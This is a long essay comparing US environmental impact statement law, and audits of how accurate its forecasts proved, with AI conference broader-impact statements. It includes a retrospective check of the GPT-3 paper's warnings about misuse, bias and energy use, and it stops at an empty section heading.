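NEPA originally had no general provision for lawsuits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, most challengers sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, an older law about agency decisions in general. The first important case on how much NEPA required of agencies concerned a nuclear power station at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland.

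The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear plants, had found an easy way to comply. Its staff wrote an environmental statement, which accompanied the application through the licensing process. But the boards that held the hearings did not have to consider environmental issues unless somebody raised them.

In 1971 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected the Atomic Energy Commission's rules for handling environmental impact statements. Judge J. Skelly Wright asked what purpose a statement could have if officials merely passed it along, unopened, with the other papers. The court required the Commission to rewrite its rules and weigh environmental effects throughout its process. It also held that judges should overturn a decision if the agency had not considered those effects fully and in good faith.

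NeurIPS's 2020 rule was much like the one the court rejected, since a statement accompanied every paper but could not get the paper rejected on its own. No outside body could tell the organisers that the rule was inadequate.

The limits of NEPA became clearest in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, a case about a proposed ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service's EIS discussed the danger to a herd of mule deer and possible ways to reduce it. An appeals court ruled that the Service also needed a fully developed plan for mitigation, meaning measures to reduce a predicted harm. In 1989 the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that NEPA prohibited "uninformed" decisions but not "unwise" ones. The Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer in the herd, provided that it had followed the procedure and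 no other law prohibited the approval.

Lawyers call the requirement to prepare an environmental impact statement a procedural duty, because it requires studying and disclosing effects but not choosing the less harmful option.

The same case settled which possible disasters agencies had to consider. The council had once required a "worst case analysis" when important information was missing. In 1986 it replaced this with a duty to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, including unlikely catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported them, and the Supreme Court accepted the change. A similar standard would be useful for conference statements.

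### The "hard look"

Judges test whether an agency has met its procedural duty by asking if it took a "hard look" at the consequences. They read the agency's documents and check whether it examined the serious effects, used sound data, dealt with contrary evidence and explained its conclusion. They are not supposed to ask whether they would have made the same choice.

A Forest Service impact statement should fail the test if it says a resort would not disturb the deer but the agency has not counted them or answered state biologists who disagree. ICML's ready-made statement would certainly fail too. The Forest Service should pass if it counts the deer, predicts that half will die, and answers the biologists, even if it then approves the resort.

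An agency can complete an environmental impact statement (EIS) and then do what it always intended, but the requirement still has force, partly because it can lead to delay. A court that found a serious flaw could cancel the approval until the agency had redone the work, which gave opponents bargaining power and officials a reason to be careful from the start. An EIS can also reveal that a project would break another environmental law, one that does restrict what an agency may approve. And the officials who write it know that hostile readers with lawyers and their own experts will examine it. Stanford's faculty panel put similar pressure on some applicants.

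The pressure on agencies came mainly from the lower courts. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, counts eighteen NEPA cases that the Supreme Court has decided. In all eighteen, the Court reversed a ruling in favour of environmental groups or their allies. Suing could still put pressure on agencies, because very few cases reach the Supreme Court and an agency could not know in advance that its own would be one of them.

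### What changed from 2023 to 2025

In 2023 Congress limited an EIS to 150 pages, or 300 for a project of "extraordinary complexity", and gave agencies two years to finish it. For the shorter environmental assessments, the limits are 75 pages and one year. Citations and appendices don't count towards the page limits. Agencies can extend the deadlines after consulting the applicant, but a developer can ask a court to enforce a missed deadline.

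The 2023 amendments also require agencies to let a developer draft its own EIS under supervision. The agency must evaluate the draft independently and take responsibility for it. This brings NEPA closer to conference practice, in which researchers describe the dangers of the work they want to publish. Since July 2025, a developer can pay 125% of the expected cost of the review to have an EIS finished in one year.

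The council's regulations had turned NEPA's few clauses into a standard procedure, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order under which the council had made them binding. The council withdrew the regulations in an interim rule the following month and made the withdrawal final in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (Council on Environmental Quality, 2026). It reasoned that without the order it might have no authority to bind other agencies. It had received about 108,000 comments, some 83% of them form letters, and adopted the rule without changes.

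Agencies now follow their own procedures, and more than a dozen issued new ones in the summer of 2025. The council still offers guidance and a template, but the guidance is not binding, according to Harvard EELP's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026). The July 2025 text of NEPA requires agencies to ask for public comment when they begin an EIS, but doesn't require them to give the public a draft to criticise. People can therefore suggest what an agency should study, but without a draft they can't point out what it got wrong.

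In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled on the Utah railway in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. It voted 8–0 to reverse an appeals court ruling that the Board should have looked further at the effects of more oil drilling at one end of the route and more refining at the other. NEPA did not require the Board to consider projects "separate in time and place" from the railway, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). The Court also told judges to give agencies "substantial deference". It called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", in a passage reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

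The ruling makes it easier for an agency to leave out indirect harms, which are often the hardest to foresee. One reasonable argument for this is that a railway board knows little about refineries and has no power over them. But the line's main purpose was to carry oil, so more drilling was a realistic possibility. ICML's exemption for speculative uses raises a similar problem.

The Court also weakened the penalty for a poor statement. The law firm Perkins Coie's analysis, *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*, notes that judges no longer have to cancel an approval while the agency corrects a flawed review. They can still do so if they think the flaw is serious enough.

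### The law of December 2026

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act takes away most of judges' power to stop a project over a flawed review. According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), a court that finds a flawed review can now only send it back to the agency, and the project may proceed in the meantime. A court also cannot temporarily halt work solely because of a possible NEPA violation. Opponents have 150 days to sue, down from as many as six years. For projects whose comment period falls after the signing, they must also have raised the issue in a public comment and must allege direct harm to themselves.

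Supporters of the permitting bill wanted a faster and more predictable process. They included renewable energy developers, oil and gas companies, manufacturers and many unions (Geman, 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*). Many environmental groups and several tribal groups opposed the bill.

The shorter deadline is the most noticeable change but probably not the most important. Bookbinder (2026), in a memo opposing the October version of the bill, called 150 days "more than enough time" for anyone who had followed the review. The rule about comments is also defensible, because it encourages critics to speak up while the agency can still use what they know.

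The courts' loss of the power to stop a project matters much more. As Joule Post describes the law, a court can still order an agency to redo its work, so Bookbinder's conclusion that the bill would make what remained of NEPA "unenforceable" is slightly too strong. But a better comparison of routes is of little use if the railway is already half built. An agency that expects this has less reason to get the first version right.

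The law is days old, no court has interpreted it, and agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures. Opponents may still be able to stop a project under other laws. But the research on what NEPA achieved comes from the decades when a judge could halt a project over a bad EIS. Any success in those decades is much weaker evidence for disclosure alone than for disclosure backed by that threat.

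### Tying the assessment to the permit

The European Union connects the impact report more closely to the decision on a project. Under its directive on environmental impact assessment, first adopted in 1985, national authorities cannot permit certain projects without an environmental assessment. Some types, such as large power stations, always need one, and authorities decide case by case whether others do. The developer writes the report, and the authority consults the public and other official bodies before reaching its own "reasoned conclusion" about the project's significant environmental effects.

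Since amendments in 2014, the authority has had to include this conclusion in the permit, together with any environmental conditions and, where appropriate, a duty to monitor the effects. If the permit for a ski resort required a corridor for deer, the developer would have to provide one. Under *Methow Valley*, the Forest Service only had to discuss such measures. Even so, the directive allows a European authority to approve a harmful project after a proper assessment.

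Another option is to give the decision to someone whose main job is protecting the environment. Ontario did this in the 1990s, according to Ortolano and Shepherd. The province's environment minister decided whether to approve projects that needed a full assessment, and usually referred controversial ones to an independent board. Under NEPA, by contrast, the agency that wants to build a highway can assess the project and then approve it.

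NeurIPS had an advantage over NEPA on this point because its program chairs had no stake in any particular paper and could refuse to publish it. They had more direct power over authors than most judges have had over agencies, but they chose not to use it against poor statements. Since December 2026, the two systems have looked most alike in the last row of this table.

| | NEPA | NeurIPS, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
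| Trigger | A major federal action with reasonably foreseeable significant effects; shorter review or none for the rest | Every submitted paper |
| Timing | Before the agency approves the project | After the research is finished |
| Author | The responsible agency, or the developer under its supervision | The researchers |
| Required alternatives | A reasonable range, including no action | None |
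| Outside comment | Other agencies and the public | Peer reviewers; ethics reviewers for some flagged papers |
| Who decides | The agency responsible for the action | The program chairs |
| Penalty for poor work | Until December 2026, a court could cancel the approval or halt construction; now it can only order a correction, according to Joule Post | No rejection on the statement alone |

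## Do required forecasts of harm come true?

Forecasts in environmental impact statements are right more often than flatly wrong, but many are too vague to check. Researchers know this from audits that compare these forecasts with what happened afterwards. Most of the larger audits cover projects from the 1970s to the 1990s.

### Checking 29 American statements

In Environment Canada's conference proceedings *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987), Paul Culhane described one of the broadest audits of environmental impact statements. His team randomly sampled 150 statements filed between 1974 and 1978, then chose 29 whose projects had gone ahead. The 29 covered dams, highways, nuclear plants, housing and a national park.

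The 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts, counting every passage about a project's future consequences as a forecast. Of these, 262 (24%) were quantified, 123 (11%) predicted no impact, and the remaining 720 were purely verbal. Only one forecast gave a numerical probability. For most of the others, readers had to guess how likely the effect was from words such as "will" or "could".

The team then looked for evidence on 239 impacts, using records that agencies and local governments already kept and interviews with 120 people who knew the projects. Adequate measurements existed for only 53% of the impacts, so the researchers often relied on interviews, documents or a simple check that something had been done. They had planned a statistical analysis, but the data were too uneven, so they rated each case by judgment instead.

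| How the forecast compared with the outcome | Impacts | Share of 239 |
|---|---|---|
| Close, or complicated but basically right | 69 | 29% |
| Within the range of a vague forecast | 64 | 27% |
| Hard to fault: nothing forecast and nothing seen, obvious, or not yet due | 21 | 9% |
| Wrong about the size of the effect, or doubtful in some other way | 65 | 27% |
| Contradicted by events, or a harm missed or badly understated | 20 | 8% |

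Culhane called the forecasts "not inaccurate" and said the double negative was deliberate. Events had flatly contradicted few of them, but only about a third were "tolerably accurate". Most of the forecasts can be said to have held up only if the vague ones, in the second row of the table, are counted as successes.

Agencies were most accurate when forecasting their own behaviour. On a four-point scale of accuracy, their promises of mitigation averaged 3.28, compared with 2.80 for all 239 impacts. Forecasts on controversial subjects averaged only 2.29. An agency can keep a promise to monitor blasting more easily than it can predict what other people will do. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, justified deepening a shipping channel near Boston by forecasting that bigger tankers would use it. Fewer came, because their main customer, a power station, closed at about the same time.

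Misuse is hard for AI researchers to predict because it depends on what strangers do, but they should be better at predicting their own safeguards.

### Forecasts that nothing could contradict

Two housing projects in Culhane's sample show that vague forecasts are harder to prove wrong. In 1977 the US housing department assessed a subdivision in Virginia, just north of a firing range used by prison officers and police. It wrote that there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983 a group of military police shot so badly that a few dozen stray bullets hit houses and gardens, clearly proving the forecast wrong.

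The same department assessed an apartment complex in St. Paul, Minnesota. It noted that school enrolment was falling and concluded that the schools had "sufficient capacity" for any new pupils. Enrolment at the local school then levelled off at about 300. The school had held almost 600 a few years earlier, so the forecast would have fitted any outcome from a further fall to a doubling. Culhane rated it as accurate only because it was so broad.

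The forecasting researcher Peter Duinker argued at the same conference that forecasts are "better quantitative and wrong than qualitative and untestable". Culhane disagreed, writing that Congress had made agencies write thousands of statements to make officials think and to let outsiders examine their plans, not so that "number-crunching evaluators could test nice data". He considered the school forecast perfectly sensible, even if it was hard to audit.

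He is right that the St. Paul forecast answered the practical question of whether the city would need another classroom. But the department could have answered it just as well with a claim that someone could check, such as that the school had room for 600 pupils and enrollment would stay below that number. The Corps did this when it promised that vibration from its blasting near Boston would not exceed 0.5 inches per second at the nearest building, and a contractor measured every blast. A limit like this doesn't require anyone to predict an exact value, and it would suit many AI harms. A research group that can't predict how many fake images people will make with its model can still say that a named detector should catch at least 80% of them.

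### What the percentages measure

The largest British audit looks more encouraging. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions from 28 projects. They judged 383 accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. They could not audit the other 377, mainly because of missing data, vague or ambiguous predictions, or the predictions' timing.

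The accuracy rate is therefore 79% (383 of 488) for the predictions they could audit, and 44% (383 of 865) if the total includes the ones they couldn't. The 79% rate applies to the unaudited predictions only if those were just as accurate, and there is no particular reason to think so. Depending on how they turned out, the true rate for all 865 could be anywhere from 44% to 88%.

Ralf Buckley, an environmental scientist, audited the quantified, scientifically testable predictions in Australia's impact statements. Their average accuracy was 44%, with a standard error of 5 points, though this is a different measure from the earlier 44%. The average was 33% where the impact was worse than forecast and 53% where it was as forecast or milder.

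Buckley's 44% figure must measure how close each prediction came, not how many predictions came true. The 33% figure covers impacts that were worse than forecast, and every prediction in that group was wrong, so a count of correct ones would be zero. He probably compared the predicted and actual amounts as a ratio. If so, a mine that was expected to release 100 tonnes of dust and released 300 would score 33%, and a typical underestimate was out by a factor of about three.

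For the averages of 33% and 53% to combine into 44%, about 45% of the predictions must have been too optimistic. Errors went in both directions about equally often, so there is little sign that developers systematically underestimated harm. But predictions that understated harm were further off, and these figures cover only predictions precise enough to test.

A third method starts with the impacts that occurred and counts how many had been predicted. Morrison-Saunders (1996), in *EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance*, recorded 75 impacts at six projects in Western Australia. The projects' assessors had predicted 57% of them accurately and 29% inaccurately, and had not expected the other 14%. This method comes closer to measuring how much of the damage someone had warned about, which is what a project's neighbours would want to know.

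Readers of an impact statement usually get no help in judging how far to trust it. *Inclusion of uncertainty in Environmental Impact Assessment in Greenland* (Larsen, 2021) cites earlier research that found assessors rarely acknowledge uncertainty explicitly. In one set of 22 cases, decision-makers often didn't know that the predictions were uncertain and had little access to the data and assumptions behind them. A forecast that is off by a factor of three is much less harmful if officials know that such errors are common.

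### Harms that nobody listed

Audits differ most in how many unpredicted impacts they found. Wood and colleagues found only six across 28 projects, and Culhane's interviews identified three across 29, two of them minor and beneficial. But Buckley reports that "many impacts" at 23 Australian mining projects had not been predicted.

Mines may be harder to forecast than housing, but the audit method matters too. An auditor who starts with the forecasts and looks up the outcomes will notice an unpredicted effect only if someone mentions it or happened to measure it. Agencies in Culhane's study kept the poorest records on physical and biological effects, the main concern of NEPA. Buckley adds that developers often alter a project after the assessment, and that monitoring programs often measure something other than what the assessors predicted. Researchers can also go years without making an obvious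 comparison. According to the preface to *The reliability of predictions in Environmental Impact Statements*, a study published by the campaign group Earthworks, its researchers knew of no earlier systematic comparison of predicted and actual water quality at mines.

More recent audits seem to be scarce, but in a British one, researchers avoided this problem by collecting the evidence themselves. Lintott, Richardson and colleagues, in *Ecological impact assessments fail to reduce risk of bat casualties* (2016), surveyed wind farms for dead bats and obtained the original ecological assessments for 29 of them. In 18 of these, the assessors had decided that they didn't need to survey for bats or that the turbines would have no significant effect on protected species. Yet more than one bat a month was dying at nine of the sites that assessors had ranked as lowest risk. The highest death rate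 was at a site where the developer had taken measures to protect bats.

Sites with a higher predicted risk tended to have more deaths, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.36, where 1 would be perfect). This may be partly because turbines attract bats, perhaps because insects gather there. If so, a forecast based on even a careful survey before construction would be wrong, because building the wind farm changes how the bats behave. AI developers have a similar difficulty when they test a model before release, because people find new uses for it afterwards.

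It is easier to predict which species live at a site than how a project will affect them. According to *A retrospective view of the quality of the fauna component*, the impact statement for Olympic Dam, an Australian mine, had listed over 95% of the amphibian, reptile and bird species recorded there in the following decade. The review of existing literature contributed much more to this than the pilot field survey did. Citing the 95% as evidence of foresight would overstate it, because a list of species doesn't forecast what the mine will do to them.

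### Rare accidents

Forecasts of rare accidents are the most relevant to AI safety, but they are also the hardest to audit because most of the accidents never happen. In the same Environment Canada volume, Donald Hunsaker and Donald Lee looked for facilities where an accident had happened. They found four that had an impact statement and were monitored after the accident.

For an underground oil store in Louisiana, officials had considered fires and explosions, and expected a fire to be localised, with some smoke and damage to nearby vegetation. In September 1978, workers were removing pipe from a well when oil escaped and its vapour caught fire. The fire killed one worker and burned for six days. The well released 72,000 barrels of oil, and the cleanup cost about $20 million. Monitoring over the next year showed that the stress on vegetation visible after the fire had faded, but that oil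 remained in the marsh. The officials had correctly predicted the kind of accident and some of the damage, but had badly underestimated the scale.

Regulators had estimated the radiation dose that people near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania would receive if a large break drained the reactor's coolant. In March 1979 the reactor lost coolant through a valve that stuck open instead, and the operators then switched off the pumps that were replacing the lost coolant. The regulators had foreseen a loss of coolant but not how it would happen, so a plan based on their forecast would have prepared people for the wrong sequence of events.

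The four cases suggest that a broad category such as "loss of coolant" is much easier to predict than the chain of mistakes that leads to it. But they were chosen because something went wrong, so they can't show how often assessors miss an accident, or how many of the disasters assessors describe never occur.

### When a warning prevents the harm

A forecast of harm may also not come true because people acted on it. Morrison-Saunders recorded 340 predictions at the six Australian projects he studied, and 44% of them had no corresponding impact. In about a third of those cases, someone had taken a measure that prevented the impact. A simple audit would count these predictions as false alarms, even though the requirement was meant to prevent harm.

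One case concerned a mineral processing plant that had released foul-smelling gas. When its owners proposed to double its capacity, they promised to improve the pollution controls on both the old and new parts, and predicted that total emissions would fall. Apart from an occasional complaint, the smell went away.

A wrong forecast can also be useful if it helps people know where to look. The builders of a dam predicted that lampreys, eel-like fish that swim upstream to spawn, would get past it by crawling overland. The design of the wall prevented this, but managers were watching for it and saw the fish fail. They smoothed the surface and added mesh to guide the fish, and monitoring showed that the changes worked.

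For this reason Morrison-Saunders considers accuracy a poor measure of success by itself. An assessor could correctly predict a dozen trivial effects and miss a permanent one. His argument is sound, but it makes a requirement harder to evaluate, because its defenders can count accurate warnings, prevented harms and useful mistakes as successes. The only protection against this is to record in advance what people would do about each predicted harm, so that an auditor can tell prevention from luck. Audits also leave out any projects that officials abandoned because of a forecast.

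### Has anyone audited AI impact statements?

Nobody seems to have compared the predictions in a set of conference impact statements with later events, although the 2020 NeurIPS statements are now six years old. Researchers have instead judged how plausible, specific or complete such statements are.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether forecasts of harm come true, by comparing the types of risk that developers mention with the types seen in real events. The researchers collected model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish with their models, from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They extracted 37,401 mentions of risk and sorted them into seven types. They sorted 869 real events from the AI Incident Database, which is built from news reports, in the same way.

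| Type of harm | Developers' mentions of risk | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

There was a large gap between forecasts and incidents for malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. Academic researchers came closer than developers, with malicious use making up 17% of the risks they listed, so developers could have learned about this danger from academic research.

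But the table is weak evidence about foresight. The incidents didn't necessarily involve the models that the cards describe, and most people who share a small language model have no reason to warn about fake video. Journalists report a deepfake scam more readily than a slow loss of jobs, so the shares of incidents don't match the true shares of harm. Developers also copied most of their risk sections from one another, so a few popular texts could dominate the left-hand column. And many incidents came before the cards, so a developer who named the right category may have been repeating the news rather than predicting harm.

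Even a perfect match between the columns would not show that any particular warning came true. For example, one risk extracted from the cards, for a video model, was "outputs realistic faces". Rao and colleagues point out that this could lead to many different harms. Almost any deepfake scandal would seem to confirm the warning, but the warning alone would not have helped anyone prevent the scandal.

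### Testing the GPT-3 statement

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, has the longest NeurIPS impact statement of 2020, which makes it a natural one to audit. The statement covers misuse, bias and energy. It is far from typical and should contain good forecasts if any statement does, because OpenAI had been studying misuse since it delayed the release of GPT-3's predecessor in 2019.

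On misuse, the researchers warned that language models could assist "any socially harmful activity that relies on generating text". They gave a list of examples that included misinformation, phishing and cheating on essays. Several later events seem to match, and others don't:

| Harm | In the 2020 statement? | A later event |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating at school | Yes | New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 |
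| Phishing | Yes | Microsoft and OpenAI reported in February 2024 that state-backed hackers had used language models to draft phishing messages |
| Misinformation | Yes | OpenAI reported in May 2024 that it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns, none of which seemed to have gained much of an audience |
| People trusting invented facts | No | A judge fined two New York lawyers in June 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up |
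| Use of copyrighted writing | No | The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 |
| Harm to vulnerable users | No | The parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him |

The forecasts did come true, but they were easy to get right. The general warning covers every harmful use of text, so no event could have contradicted it, and the examples gave no dates, amounts or probabilities. The essay warning was the most useful example, because a school could have acted on it in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT made the problem urgent.

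One passage was a better forecast. The researchers reported that they had seen people discuss misuse online but had found no successful attempts, and that professional analysts had noticed no change in how state-backed hackers worked. They suspected that malicious users would become more interested once the models were more reliable and easier to steer. They gave a reason and a condition for this forecast, which has broadly come true.

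The section on bias consisted mostly of measurements. GPT-3 associated 83% of 388 occupations more strongly with men than with women, and linked words such as "terrorism" to Islam more than to other religions. These results are the most solid part of the statement because anyone could check them immediately. The accompanying forecast, that such models could entrench stereotypes, is so vague that it is hard to imagine an event that would confirm or refute it.

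On energy, the researchers acknowledged that training used a great deal of computing power but noted that the finished model was "surprisingly efficient". They estimated that it would use about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents' worth of electricity, to write 100 pages. That estimate may well have been right, but the effect on the environment depends on how many pages people ask for. If 500 million people each generated 100 pages a week, they would use about 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, roughly as much as a million American homes. The statement gave the energy use per page, but nobody in 2020 knew that so many people would want a chatbot.

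The three misses in the table all involve either people using the product as intended or the way the company built it, while the researchers' discussion of misuse concentrated on criminals and propagandists. It would be harsh to blame the researchers for all three, because GPT-3 was then a text predictor that few outsiders had tried, and teenagers were not yet using it as a companion on their phones.

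This exercise also shows how hindsight can distort an audit. The researchers' list included "abuse of legal and governmental processes", but the phrase appeared in a discussion of deliberate misuse, and the lawyers with the invented cases had fooled themselves. A generous reader who knows about those cases could easily stretch the phrase to cover them and change that row from "no" to "yes".

The choice of events is just as open to bias. The table lists harms that became famous, so it can't show how many of the statement's warnings did not come true, and a different set of six could have made the researchers look much better or much worse. In a fairer test, one person would read only the statement and write down what would count as success or failure for each warning. Another person, who had not read it, would compile the list of harms. The test would also need to include ordinary papers,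 because GPT-3 is easier to check than most. So many people used its successors that journalists and courts recorded what went wrong, but nobody has been tracking what followed from most of the other 1,897 papers from that year.

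## Did environmental assessment change what got built?

Environmental assessment changed many projects, but mostly in their details. In most of the British and Dutch studies from the 1990s, about half to two thirds of assessed projects had design changes. Officials seldom refused a project or made a different decision because of an assessment.

A forecast can change what gets built even if it is wrong. For example, a developer may build a noise barrier because of a forecast that later turns out to be far too high. Officials may also ignore accurate forecasts. Researchers disagree about what makes an assessment influential, which matters for AI because conferences could copy only some of the possible mechanisms.

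### Four ways an assessment could work

Ortolano and Shepherd consider the textbook account of environmental assessment unrealistic, because an agency's narrow goals and internal rivalries often determine what it builds. In the textbook account, officials set objectives, read predictions of what each alternative would do, and choose the best one, so better information leads to better decisions. If this account is right, accurate assessments should change more decisions than vague ones, and officials should fairly often switch to a different alternative.

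In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), Serge Taylor studied agency staff. An agency that must write assessments has to employ specialists to do it, and many of them care strongly about the environment. Murray's thesis comparing these theories, *Environmental Assessment* (1990), reports Taylor's figures for the US Forest Service, which had 286 environmental specialists in 1966 and 1,776 in 1983. If these specialists are what changes projects, agencies with more of them should produce less harmful projects, and most changes should happen before anyone publishes a document. The staffing figures don't prove this, since Congress passed several other environmental laws in the 1970s that also created work for specialists.

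Other researchers give more weight to pressure from outsiders. A published assessment gives neighbours, campaigners and rival agencies facts to use against a project and, in the United States, grounds to sue. If this pressure is what changes projects, changes should be most common where a project has organised opponents, regardless of the quality of the science. Taylor thought pressure from inside and outside an agency worked together, because an agency that has to answer the public can't easily ignore its own biologists.

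The slowest mechanism is a change in values. The political scientist Robert Bartlett argued that assessment gradually alters the standards by which officials judge a project. *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) lists Bartlett and Kurian (1999) among the writers who would judge assessment partly by whether it gives ecological values more legitimacy. If Bartlett is right, engineers would eventually avoid wetlands without being told to, even on projects that needed no assessment. This is hard to test because assessed and unassessed projects would both improve, so comparing them would show no difference.

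Murray adds a more cynical possibility, that governments adopt assessment to calm critics and then decide as they always did. If so, assessment should produce many documents but change hardly any projects.

### How often did projects change?

Cashmore and colleagues collected the studies that had tried to measure this. Most were British or Dutch.

| Sample | How researchers judged it | Projects with changes |
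|---|---|---|
| 47 British projects (1994) | Statements, questionnaires and interviews | 51% |
| 40 British planning decisions (1997) | Documents and interviews | 68% |
| 10 of those British decisions that went to a public inquiry (1995) | Questionnaires and interviews | None, according to planning inspectors; 10%, according to developers |
| 100 Dutch projects (1997) | More than 600 telephone responses | 52% |
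| 18 statements from Britain, Germany and Spain (1996) | Analysis of the statements | 95% |

These figures are too high for assessment to have been purely symbolic, but most of the changes seem to have been small. In an early part of the first British study, Kobus and Lee found minor changes in 47% of cases and major ones in 11%. Cashmore and colleagues describe the usual result as "fine tuning", which seldom affected a project's location. In the European study, by contrast, researchers rated three quarters of the British changes as major, but the study covered only six British statements and used different researchers in each country.

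For the 1997 British study, Wood and Jones asked planning officers what would have happened without an assessment. In one case (3%), the officer thought the decision would have gone the other way. In 47% of cases, the officers thought the assessment had made no difference to the decision. In the other 50%, they would have decided the same way but had found the assessment useful, for example in setting conditions on the permit. With only 40 decisions, the true share of reversals could be above 10%, but is unlikely to be large. Outright refusals were uncommon elsewhere too. In a survey of 14 jurisdictions, six reported no rejections and the other eight reported rejecting 1–20% of projects.

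Timing explains much of this. Ortolano and Shepherd note that developers often start the assessment after they have settled the type, size and location of a project, and occasionally after construction has begun. By then, mitigation is the easiest thing to change. This ranges from dropping or scaling down a harmful part of the project, at best, to buying similar land elsewhere to make up for what the project destroys, at worst.

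*Environmental Assessment in a Changing World* (Sadler, 1996) reports an international study that asked people who work with assessments for their opinions. Canada's assessment agency and the profession's international association led the study. Cashmore and colleagues give the main percentages from its 324 questionnaires. Of the respondents, 56% thought assessment was very or moderately influential in redesigning projects, and 48% thought the same about choosing sites. Only 18% thought it always or often avoided irreversible changes.

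More than half of these respondents belonged to the association, so they had a professional interest in praising assessment. Cashmore and colleagues quote one critic who asked, "What else would one expect an emerging profession to state?" The respondents' criticisms are therefore more believable than their praise. Most of the association's members thought that current practice was at best marginally successful at making verifiable predictions and at advising officials on alternatives. Assessment would have to do both well if it worked mainly by informing a rational decision.

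The answer also depends heavily on which evidence researchers use. In a Dutch study of ten assessments, researchers found an effect in two cases when they relied on project documents, in four when they reconstructed what had happened, and in six when they asked the people involved. Stanford's ethics review had the same problem, since far more researchers reported an influence than could name a specific change.

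As Cashmore and colleagues describe them, none of these studies compared assessed projects with similar unassessed ones. Developers revise their plans for many reasons, including cost, so some of these changes would have happened anyway. But the studies miss any project that a developer never proposed because it would have looked bad in an assessment.

Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) uses a collection of 120,000 US documents to examine how agencies choose between types of review and how long the reviews take. Researchers could try using the same collection to check how often agencies changed their preferred alternative between the draft and final statements.

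### Who made the difference?

Even a bad assessment can help a project's opponents, as one did when a dam was proposed on Taiwan's Liwu River. The assessors gave the scenery that the dam would destroy a numerical rating, which opponents ridiculed. After a second assessment and a new review of the economics, Taiwan halted the dam and made the area a national park. Ortolano and Shepherd, who describe the case, don't say how much the new economic figures mattered, so the opposition may not have been the only reason the dam was halted.

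An earlier case from New Zealand shows why the assessment shouldn't get too much credit either. The government wanted to raise Lake Manapouri to generate electricity for an aluminium smelter, and 265,000 people signed a petition against it. A new government dropped the plan in 1972, a year before New Zealand introduced environmental assessment. If the campaign had succeeded a few years later, researchers might well have credited assessment for the result.

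Specialists seem to need allies. In the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos, the environmental agency tried to use assessments to influence the economic ministries, and the ministries obstructed the whole programme. Something similar happened in Kenya. Specialists' position within an agency also matters. For *Structure and Process*, Shapiro (2017) interviewed people who had worked on environmental assessments and cost-benefit analyses, and found that more independent analysts could more easily challenge a decision their agency preferred, although independence also had drawbacks.

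The most direct evidence for a change in values comes from the Dutch telephone survey. The researchers recorded an indirect effect, such as a change in people's skills or values rather than in the decision at hand, for 65% of the projects. The figure is high, but it relies on people's own accounts of how they had changed.

The British results suggest that assessment can change projects without lawsuits, at least in modest ways. Ortolano and Shepherd consider the courts' influence on American practice unusual, yet British developers altered their plans in most cases. These developers needed permission from a planning authority, which could refuse it or attach conditions. In Sadler's survey, 72% of respondents thought assessment was very or moderately influential in setting such conditions, a larger share than for either redesign or siting.

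### Changing a project to avoid the statement

These studies concentrate on projects that had a full assessment, but in the United States most of the effect may be on projects that avoided one. Karkkainen (2002), in *Toward a smarter NEPA*, argues that the full environmental impact statement unintentionally acts as a "penalty default", a rule so unattractive that people change their behaviour to avoid it.

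Suppose a highway department wants to build a road through a wetland. If the damage would be significant, the department has to write an environmental impact statement (EIS), which typically takes more than two years. But if it keeps the damage below that threshold by putting the road on a bridge, it can write a short environmental assessment that ends in a finding of no significant impact (FONSI). Lawyers call this a "mitigated FONSI". The bridge might protect more of the wetland than an EIS would have, but a researcher who looked only for changes in EISs would miss it.

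*The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom* describes how a developer reduces the one or two effects that would otherwise require a full impact statement, and compares this to applying a tourniquet. The article adds that developers who start the assessment early may discover problems while they can still move the project. The British studies seldom found changes as fundamental as a change of site.

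*Institutionalizing the Mitigated FONSI* (Rawlins, 2007) gives figures from the Council on Environmental Quality that show how large this hidden effect could be. Agencies wrote about 2,000 EISs in 1973, counting drafts and supplements, but an average of 508 a year between 1990 and 1995. By 1993 they were writing about 50,000 short assessments a year. If 5% of those led to a real improvement, they would improve 2,500 projects a year, about five times the number of EISs. The 5% is invented, and the real share could be much higher or lower.

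### Did anyone keep the promises?

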